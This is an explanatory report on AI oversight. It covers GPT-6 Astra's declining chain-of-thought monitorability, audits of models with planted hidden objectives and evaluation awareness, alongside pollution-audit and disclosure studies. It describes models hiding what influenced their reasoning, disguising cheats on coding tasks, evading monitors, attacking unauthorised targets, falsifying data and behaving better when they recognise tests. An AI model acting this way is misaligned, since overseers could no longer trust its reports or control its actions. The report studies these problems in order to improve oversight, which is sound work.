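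Most of the decline came from Astra writing less, and sometimes nothing. When it wrote more, the difference from Sol largely disappeared in several tests but persisted in two. One of those two tests added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion changed the pattern of Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning justified them on grounds that appeared independent of it. The cook would face the same problem if her employer's view influenced the model but the model's reasoning mentioned only her dates of employment.

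In another test, which used impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a cheat as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way round the rules. OpenAI doesn't think this was necessarily deliberate. Astra did improve in two tests, where its final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. A model's final answers might therefore become more candid while the reasoning behind them becomes less so.

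The UK AI Security Institute could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear.

Astra was also better than Sol at avoiding monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites only tests of this kind when it calls the model harder to monitor. This understates the problem, because the system card reports a decline in the ordinary tests too.

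Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models, and OpenAI is still investigating why. The company is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it, and quite confident that design changes don't explain the increase. It found that control rises along with the ability to solve problems without writing out the reasoning.

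Pachocki gives three broader reasons for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

### Better conduct or weaker evidence

Although Astra became harder to monitor, its measured conduct improved sharply. OpenAI devised one test after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The test gives a model very hard hacking exercises that include an easier target it has no permission to attack. The launch announcement reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The system card reports 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort and 59.6% in an updated version of the test, with Astra at zero in both.

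| Conduct, without OpenAI's usual safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get round a second model's refusal of a command | 5% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI's position is that good behaviour is the main protection and monitoring is an extra layer. A model that misbehaves less often needs less monitoring, but only up to a point. If it misbehaves half as often but the monitor misses 20% of cases instead of 10%, total misbehaviour halves while the undetected amount stays the same. That is still an improvement if the main worry is routine damage, but it is much less reassuring if the worry is one catastrophic act that a monitor might have stopped.

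The opposite reading is that monitors have become less able to show whether Astra behaves well. This objection applies less to the planted-target tests, because testers can see whether a model attacks the target without reading its reasoning. It applies more to OpenAI's replay of 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Sol and Astra, which used a monitor that read the models' chains of thought to look for misbehaviour. The monitor raised 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra.

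Ignoring false alarms, if the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, it would have to have caught only 42% of Astra's for the two models to have misbehaved equally often. A drop that large seems unlikely, because serious acts, such as deleting cloud data or disabling a monitoring system, are usually visible in the model's actions.

The result for minor misbehaviour is weaker. The monitor flagged 19.5% of Sol's tasks and 13.6% of Astra's, but the whole difference would be explained if it caught 90% of Sol's minor misbehaviour and only 63% of Astra's. Minor flags include deception and concealed uncertainty, which are harder to detect from actions alone. The simulation is therefore fairly good evidence that Astra does less serious damage in ordinary coding work, but weaker evidence that it is more honest.

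The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. So Astra's zero on OpenAI's planted target doesn't carry over to every similar situation, as OpenAI acknowledges.

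Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Apollo had little time and Astra often wrote that it might be in a test.

Pachocki's essay gives the second reading considerable support. He calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether good behaviour in training carries over to new situations. He says being able to check this is arguably more important at present than the alignment methods themselves, but acknowledges that OpenAI can rely on such monitoring less and less. He hopes to combine it with monitors that have access to the network's internal activity. He believes no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling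 at full speed for much longer, and he wants mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, fears that a developer could extend Astra's reported design by adding internal passes until nearly all the reasoning happens out of sight. TNW noted that he and Pachocki had both signed the 2025 warning. Greenblatt and his colleagues want developers to publish independently checked figures for opaque serial depth. The AI researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan would require any developer that moves away from written reasoning to show that its models remain just as easy to monitor.

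These proposals would make the dispute over Astra easier to settle. Outsiders currently have to take Pachocki's word for the model's depth. With a verified figure, they could tell whether hidden computation was growing, though not why Astra's control over its text had increased.

### What Google and Anthropic have reported

Davies and Bearman examined what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had disclosed by mid-October 2026. Each company reported either some loss of monitorability or concern about losing it, but the details differ.

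| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Google DeepMind: Gemini 4 Argon | Anthropic: Claude Mythos and Fable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Substantially harder to monitor | Harder to monitor than past models, but still legible and informative | Similar concerns, mainly about the Mythos models |
| Control over the chain of thought | Much higher than in GPT-5.6 Sol | No higher than in Gemini 3.1 Pro at equal length | Slightly higher in Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos Preview, with the most effective prompt |
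| Faithfulness | Lower in some tests | No systematic results in its safety reports | Some unfaithful reasoning in every model, but less in more powerful ones |
| Benefit of reading it | Reported | Reported | Reported for one set of tests |

The table doesn't show whose models are easiest to monitor, because the companies define legibility and faithfulness differently, use different tasks and mostly run the tests themselves. OpenAI's results look the worst, but OpenAI also published them in unusual detail, and a developer that ran fewer tests would have fewer problems to report.

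Davies and Bearman gave all three companies full marks for reporting how much the chain of thought adds to actions, but only partial marks for the other four conditions, such as faithfulness. Nobody has yet shown that a company can fully report on any of those four. The ratings therefore don't fully support their conclusion that developers could feasibly publish the full set of disclosures, which they base on at least one company having reported on each condition.

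They don't prescribe particular tests, partly because a developer could train its models to do well on a known one, but this makes it harder for an overseer to compare companies. They suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, or an independent verification organisation, repeat the comparison with deeper access. These evaluators could run the same unpublished tests on every model, which would allow comparison while largely preventing developers from training for the tests.

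### Capability explains only part of the decline

The link between a model's capability and how hard it is to monitor seems looser than the comparison between Astra and Sol might suggest. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9, yet Astra followed instructions about its reasoning almost four times as often. A general measure of capability would not have predicted this difference. The index may be a poor guide, though, because Astra was far ahead in some areas, scoring 39.0% on one recent set of software vulnerabilities compared with Sol's 5.5%.

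OpenAI later released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model from the same generation as Astra. It followed instructions about its chain of thought 23.2% of the time, much closer to GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.1% than to Astra's 60.9%. Google reported no increase in control from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for length. In Anthropic's tests, more powerful models gave unfaithful accounts of their reasoning less often.

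A single model can become both more capable and easier to monitor when it has more time to reason. The extra time usually helps it with hard problems, and OpenAI found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. How easily a model can be monitored seems to depend more on its ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning than on its general capability. OpenAI found that this ability and models' control over their reasoning text had risen together, but a correlation across a few generations of one company's models can't establish that one causes the other.

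### The cost of keeping reasoning readable

If longer reasoning is easier to monitor, an agency could pay for more of it. Astra's list price is $50 per million output tokens, so an extra 1,000 tokens of reasoning would cost five cents per claim, or $50,000 a year for an agency that decides a million disability claims. That is cheap compared with paying people to review the same claims. However, the patient-opinion test showed that the extra text wouldn't always contain the missing evidence. OpenAI also asked Astra to be easier to monitor, but it apparently couldn't do so.

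OpenAI now runs monitors whenever Astra uses tools, both inside the company and for customers. It describes the computing cost as significant but gives no figure.

Developers also give up a training method when they decide not to judge the chain of thought. Penalising a model for writing about cheating can teach it to leave the cheating out of its reasoning rather than to stop cheating. To avoid this, developers must correct the behaviour without directly correcting the text that reveals it.

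Hiding the text from users to protect it from such pressure makes oversight harder, because customers and most outside overseers can't read the reasoning, though the company can. They may receive summaries instead, but in the UK AI Security Institute's longest simulated hacking tasks, up to 80% of Astra's summaries were missing. Giving the raw text only to qualified evaluators, as Davies and Bearman propose, would reduce this problem without exposing the text to everyone. Someone independent of the developer could then read the reasoning about the cook's claim, although the cook herself still couldn't.

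The largest drawback of keeping models dependent on written reasoning may be lost performance. Designs that reason internally could be substantially faster and more capable, but people outside the companies mostly don't know how much a frontier developer would gain from them. Each company has reason to fear that it will give up performance while a competitor doesn't. Davies and Bearman hope that publishing comparable figures would reassure companies that their rivals were also keeping reasoning readable, and would embarrass any that weren't. They concede that embarrassment may not be enough, since OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline, attracted a lot of criticism and released the model anyway.

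OpenAI has said it won't accept further losses of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. The system card doesn't specify the limit, so an overseer couldn't tell from the card whether a future model had crossed it.

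## Experiments that test whether auditors find the truth

Under Caputo's deference to audit, courts would rely on an independent auditor's work instead of examining an agency's model themselves. This makes sense only if auditors find and report the problems that exist. Researchers have tested the honesty of auditors at factories in India, and have hidden flaws in AI models to test whether auditors can find them.

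### Factories that chose their own auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict because the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification.

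*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors probably did not take all the readings. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

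Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
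- In the second year, they paid auditors by how closely their readings matched these back-checks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

If each plant had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who invented readings at ten plants would have an 89% chance of facing at least one back-check.

Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the usual system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust) in boiler smoke, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. The auditors had also reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit.

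| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, while the back-checks found 56%. The reforms cut this gap of 29 percentage points by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so better auditors choosing to join the new system can't explain the improvement.

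About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at plants under the usual one. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. The average effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the usual system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11, though they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

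The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions and many remained over it. Honest audits changed behaviour where a bad report was likely to have consequences. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution slightly over the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities less than 10% of the time, but it did so more than 70% of the time when pollution was above ten times the limit.

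The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed system got all of them. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. If a central fund paid the fee but the plant chose the auditor, the plant could still shop for a lenient one. Without back-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee without auditing more accurately.

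Gujarat reformed its audit system in 2015. Plants still pay for their audits, but the price is now fixed and software assigns auditors at random, so plants no longer choose who audits them, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of public policies.

### Who pays for an AI audit

AI evaluators depend on the companies they examine in a way that Gujarat's auditors did not. Gujarat's factories had to hire an auditor, whereas AI developers have mostly been free to decide whether to let outsiders in at all, and an evaluator that publishes a damaging report may lose access to the next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this pressure and warns that audits could become rubber stamps if auditors compete for contracts from the companies they judge. Several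 of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing, but they are also describing a weakness in their own position.

Philanthropy and payments from developers currently fund most of this work. Brundage and colleagues discuss funding it instead through insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry. They favour further research over any one funding model, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate estimates of risk, but their losses are capped at the policy limit, so they have less reason to care about disasters far larger than that.

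The Gujarat results suggest that changing who pays would not be enough. An evaluator paid from a central fund would still need the developer's permission to start work. Random assignment would address that if the developer had to accept whoever was chosen, but it would be harder to arrange than in Gujarat, where 34 private firms took part in the second year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, and their organisations specialise, so a group that tests for deception can't easily swap places with one that tests whether a model helps with biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Such a body could commission something like back-checks.

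### Blind tests with planted flaws

An honest auditor may still miss the problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this by deliberately building a flaw into a model without telling the auditors what it was. They trained the model to exploit errors in how training scores a model's answers, partly by giving it documents that described this behaviour, and then trained it to conceal what it was doing. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of four human teams discovered the hidden goal. With so few teams, the result is statistically compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%.

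People can play such a game only once, because they then know the answer, but an AI agent can start fresh every time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that replayed the game with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and examining its internal activity. In one run, the agent suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often and confirmed this by testing.

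The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to an early theory, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If ten independent agents each had a 13% chance, at least one would succeed 75% of the time, but somebody would still have to recognise the right answer among ten reports. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

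Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing on a larger scale. They made 56 versions of an open model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flattered every user, some gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and some favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, ending each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

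The agent included the right answer among its ten guesses 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. Three other techniques helped considerably when a second model generated a wide range of prompts for them.

| Technique | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
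| Write the start of the model's answer and let it continue | 51.6% |

Having the model write the user's next message helped because the messages it produced resembled its training data. The version that favoured Anthropic's staff wrote messages from made-up users who worked there, which led the agent to ask how the model treated people from different companies. The agent had rarely found that behaviour through chat alone, but with this technique it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on versions with the milder training against confession.

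Auditors' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51% on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. The hardest models had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had received the stronger training against confession. On these models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

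The agent also failed when it had the evidence. One of the tested models became steadily more excitable as a conversation went on, and summaries given to the agent said so directly, but the agent mistook this for a wish to please the user. An auditor therefore needs both access to evidence and the judgement to interpret it. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind current ones, so a stronger auditor might do better. On the other hand, the test was easier than a real audit because every model had a flaw and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. In court, that many false accusations would make an auditor's findings much less useful.

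### Access to more than the answers

What auditors can find also depends on the access developers give them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Possible use with a benefits model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's own questions | Submit invented claims and compare the decisions |
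| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible answers | See how close a refusal was to an approval |
| White-box | The weights, internal activity and the ability to retrain the model | Search for small details that reverse a decision |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Check whether the training data included wrongful refusals |

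Casper and colleagues argue that questions and answers alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so the auditor has to guess where the problems are. An auditor with access to the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output and use this to look for failures. Retraining a model on a few examples can reveal dangerous abilities that its developer has suppressed but not removed. An auditor who can only question the model also can't tell whether the model itself is safe or a separate filter is blocking its harmful answers.

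White-box access can sometimes give evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. A thousand even-handed answers would be reassuring but not conclusive. If the auditor also couldn't tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had revealed any political views, that would be stronger evidence that the model wasn't using them.

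Developers can object that someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards and misuse the model, and that a competitor could benefit from training methods that were expensive to develop. In 2021, while lobbying on the AI Act, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, but they take the security risk seriously. They suggest letting auditors run their analyses remotely without copying the weights, or work in a secure room at the company, as nuclear inspectors do at the plants they visit. Even with remote access, an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal measurements.

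*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, notes that it carries fewer risks than deeper access, and leaves open when auditors need more. Black-box access has the advantage of showing auditors what the system actually does.

The experiments with planted flaws give some support to both sides. In AuditBench, tools that examine internal activity did worse than the best black-box techniques, and on the models most strongly trained not to confess, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. But in Anthropic's replay of the earlier game, internal activity and a search of the training data were key to winning. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Even the best black-box techniques in AuditBench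 required more control than an ordinary chat window provides. Deeper access seems worth having for some flaws, but it does not guarantee finding them.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state how much confidence their access justifies, on a scale of four assurance levels. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's claims. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. They also propose that a finding expire when the facts behind it change, since an update could make an audit misleading within days.

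### How many tests are enough

Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 10,000 uses, at random, and an auditor runs 10,000 independent tests. Each test has a 0.9999 chance of showing no harm, so the chance that the audit finds nothing is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. If the model then handled ten million requests a day, it would do the harmful thing about 1,000 times a day.

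The auditor needs about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the act at least once.

| How often the model does harm | Chance that 10,000 tests miss it | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 uses | 0.005% | about 3,000 |
| Once in 10,000 uses | 37% | about 30,000 |
| Once in 1,000,000 uses | 99% | about 3,000,000 |

These figures hold only if the auditor recognises the harmful act whenever it happens. An auditor who notices only half of such acts needs twice as many tests. The tests must also resemble real use and be independent of each other, so 10,000 slightly reworded versions of one question would not count as 10,000 tests.

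Auditors may need far fewer tests if they know where to look. Suppose a benefits model always refuses people with both a job and a business, who make up one in 10,000 claimants. A random sample would need about 30,000 claims to find the problem reliably, but an auditor who suspected it could find it with one. This is probably the best practical argument for giving auditors training data and internal test results, since either could suggest which claims to try.

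### When a model recognises the test

More tests don't help if the model behaves well whenever it recognises one. Suppose it does harm once in 10,000 real uses but recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. It would then do harm in only one test in 100,000, and an auditor who ran 30,000 tests would have a 74% chance of seeing no harm. If the model recognised every test, even a billion tests would show only how it behaves when tested.

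Models can often distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used the internal activity of six open models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUC above 0.7 for each model, which is well above chance but far from perfect. Claude Sonnet 5 appears to be better at this, since Anthropic reports that its internal activity largely separates tests from real use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects of this distinction on the model's behaviour.

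Some of the latest figures concern Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review audit transcripts for internal signs that the model thought it was in a test and let this affect a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the results from the system card:

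| Model | Audit transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The models may have recognised more tests than this without acting on it. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse. Without that information, a reader can't tell how far to discount the audit. Older figures instead measure how often a model mentioned that it might be in a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% to 15% of audits, compared with 1% to 3% for its predecessors.

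Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially improved its results, and a false explanation made them worse. A model that misunderstands a test may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

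Claude Fable 5.2 is an example of the more worrying effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when an added line said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The work took a few days and used one obviously artificial task, and peralice calls it tentative. The findings are compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's results, because the added line also hinted at what the test was measuring.

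Auditors can try to make tests more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed a language model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was the audit. For audits of cheating on coding tasks, the model chose wrongly 4.6% of the time. This rose to 32.8% when the auditing agent could use real instructions, tools and code. Audits indistinguishable from real use would score 50%. The audited model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, didn't cheat significantly more or less in the more realistic audits.

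Realism was harder to achieve when the stakes were high. In a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, audits with real materials almost never fooled the judge, and a rewritten scenario with the same materials fooled it only 19% of the time. The situation itself revealed that it was a test. Audits may therefore be least realistic for the acts that worry people most.

Another approach is to change the model instead of the test. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in tests as it did with real users. An auditor would need white-box access to do this.

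### What carries over to frontier models

Gujarat's factories could also prepare for an audit, because they knew when the auditor was coming. They could switch on their pollution controls or run the boiler gently that day. The back-checkers arrived unannounced. The nearest equivalent for a frontier model is to sample real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. Auditors would need access to customers' conversations, with privacy protections, and would still have to notice any harmful acts in them.

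But a smokestack is much easier to audit than a model. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it, so a second reading could show that the first was false. Nobody has an equally reliable instrument for measuring a model's honesty. If two teams use the same inadequate test, the second will confirm the first team's mistake. The Gujarat experiment is therefore good evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report, but it can't show whether honest AI auditors would find what matters.

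Planted flaws test more directly whether auditors find the truth, although they may not resemble real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a flaw can leave clear traces inside a model, which may make the flaw easier to find than one that developed gradually during ordinary training. It could also be harder to find, because the researchers trained their models not to confess.

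Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires a monitor changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could similarly include models with planted flaws among those it sends to auditors, and pay the auditors for accuracy. If the auditors couldn't tell which models were tests, this would show whether they find problems and whether they report them.

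The results would also indicate how much a clean report lowers the chance of a hidden flaw. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious hidden flaw, and that an auditor never raises a false alarm and finds 60% of such flaws. A clean report would reduce the chance of a flaw to about 9%. If the auditor found only 22%, as the agent did on the hardest models in AuditBench, the chance would still be about 16%.

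## Field studies of mandatory records and disclosure

In Gujarat, researchers could check an auditor's figure by measuring the same smoke again. Researchers rarely have a second measurement when they study laws that require records or disclosures, so they usually compare the firms a law covers with others and look for evidence of its results outside the paperwork. They have done this with varying success for factories, restaurants, banks and employers.

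### Factories that write their own plans

A regulator who wants less of a toxic chemical in a river can order every factory to install a particular filter, but this requires knowing what works in each factory. The regulator can instead set a limit and let factories decide how to meet it, which requires measuring how much of the chemical each one releases.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) analyses a third approach, in which the law prescribes neither the equipment nor the result. Each firm must study its own operations, plan how to reduce the risks and document what it does, and an inspector reads the plan and the records. A fish processor, for example, might have to identify every point at which bacteria could multiply, choose a safe temperature for each and log the readings.

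Coglianese and Lazer expected management-based regulation to work best where firms differ too much for one set of instructions and where regulators can't easily measure results. The firm knows its own plant better than any official does, and Coglianese and Starobin (2020), in a later chapter, *Management-Based Regulation*, add that it may find cheaper ways to achieve the same result. But Coglianese and Lazer concluded that this approach involves government in firms' affairs more than other regulation does, because officials have to intervene at several stages of production and "good management" is ambiguous. An inspector can easily check that a required filter is installed, but checking that a plan is complete doesn't establish that it is useful.

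Regulators who choose this approach under the second condition, because they can't measure results, will also struggle to find out whether it works. Toxic chemicals are a useful test because American factories already had to report their releases to a public federal register, the Toxics Release Inventory.

Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared factories under these laws with factories elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 factories. Those that had to plan reduced their total releases more. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at the source, for instance by using less of a chemical instead of capturing it afterwards.

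The comparison with other states is essential because releases were falling across the country. Fung and O'Rourke, in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*, report a 45% national fall in listed chemicals between 1988 and 1995, which they attribute to the public register. Anyone who compared only one state's releases before and after its planning law would have credited the law with much of that decline.

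Two other explanations are harder to rule out. First, the states that passed planning laws may have been ones where factories already faced growing pressure to clean up. Second, factories supply the register's figures, often as estimates, and a manager who has just spent months studying the plant's waste may estimate it differently. Another study of pollution-prevention plans, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. The increase in source reduction suggests that factories changed their practices, although that increase is also self-reported.

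How long the gains lasted matters as much as their size, but an average across factories and years doesn't show it. Planning probably helps most when somebody first looks for leaks and unnecessary solvents. Suppose a factory cuts its releases by 10% in each of the first two years and then stops improving. After eight years its releases are still 19% lower, so the law looks successful, but the last six annual plans have brought no further cuts. In that case the state could require a new plan only when the factory changes its process, instead of every year.

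### Restaurant grades and a salmonella outbreak

In 1998 Los Angeles County made restaurants display their hygiene inspection grades in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospitalisations for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Customers moving to cleaner restaurants couldn't explain the whole improvement, so the restaurants themselves seemed to have become cleaner. The study became a central example in research on disclosure.

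Sixteen years later, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis with more hospital data and with records of illnesses that must be reported by law. They concluded that the finding of a 20% fall was not robust. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California in the years before the grades were introduced. Illness then dropped sharply across the region in 1998, including in counties that hadn't changed their grading.

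Comparing Los Angeles with Northern California could mislead. Suppose, for illustration, that hospitalisations fall from 100 to 75 in Los Angeles and from 100 to 95 in Northern California, so the grades appear to have prevented 20 hospitalisations. If hospitalisations also fall from 100 to 75 in the counties next to Los Angeles, which had the same outbreak but no new grades, the apparent effect disappears. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader ran this kind of placebo test on the neighbouring counties and found the same "effect" there.

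They also found that the original design was prone to false positives, because a few outbreaks cause most of the hospitalisations. If one batch of contaminated eggs puts 100 people in hospital, a statistician should count that as closer to one event than to 100. Designs that corrected the problem could not detect even quite large effects. So the re-examination removes the evidence that grades prevented illness, but it doesn't show that grades failed to prevent it.

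In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie defended their conclusion. The fall in Los Angeles was still pronounced compared with central and Northern California, but it was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. This is a large concession, because the neighbouring counties are the better comparison. The grades might have improved kitchens in those counties too, for example in chains with branches on both sides of the county line, in which case the comparison would hide a real benefit. With so few outbreaks, it is hard to tell whether the neighbouring counties improved because of the grades or because the epidemic ended.

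Rising inspection scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because inspectors assign the scores and restaurants now have more reason to dispute them. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure laws, reports some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time. It also cites research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and significant inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

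The effect on customers is easier to believe. In San Francisco, researchers worked with the city and the review site Yelp to put hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. The inspections did not change, but people now saw the results while choosing where to eat. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that customers' intentions to buy from restaurants with low scores fell by 12% relative to those with higher scores. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second one.

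Restaurant hygiene grades are easy for customers to use. Diners see the grade before ordering, need no knowledge of bacteria to understand it, and can compare it with the grade next door and eat there instead. The owner of a restaurant with a poor grade loses business straight away and usually knows what to fix. If a disclosure lacks any of these advantages, customers can't do much of the regulator's work, even if the disclosure is accurate.

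### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Under the older approach, regulators set fixed weights for broad types of loan. Under a newer one, a bank could use its own statistical models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default, once supervisors had examined and approved the models. After that, supervisors relied on the banks' estimates. This is one of the closest precedents for Caputo's deference to audit.

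A bank gains from low risk estimates because they reduce the capital it needs. Suppose the rules require capital equal to 8% of a loan's value multiplied by a risk weight. For €100 million of loans with a weight of 100%, the bank needs €8 million. If its model implies a weight of 60%, it needs only €4.8 million and can use the other €3.2 million to support more lending.

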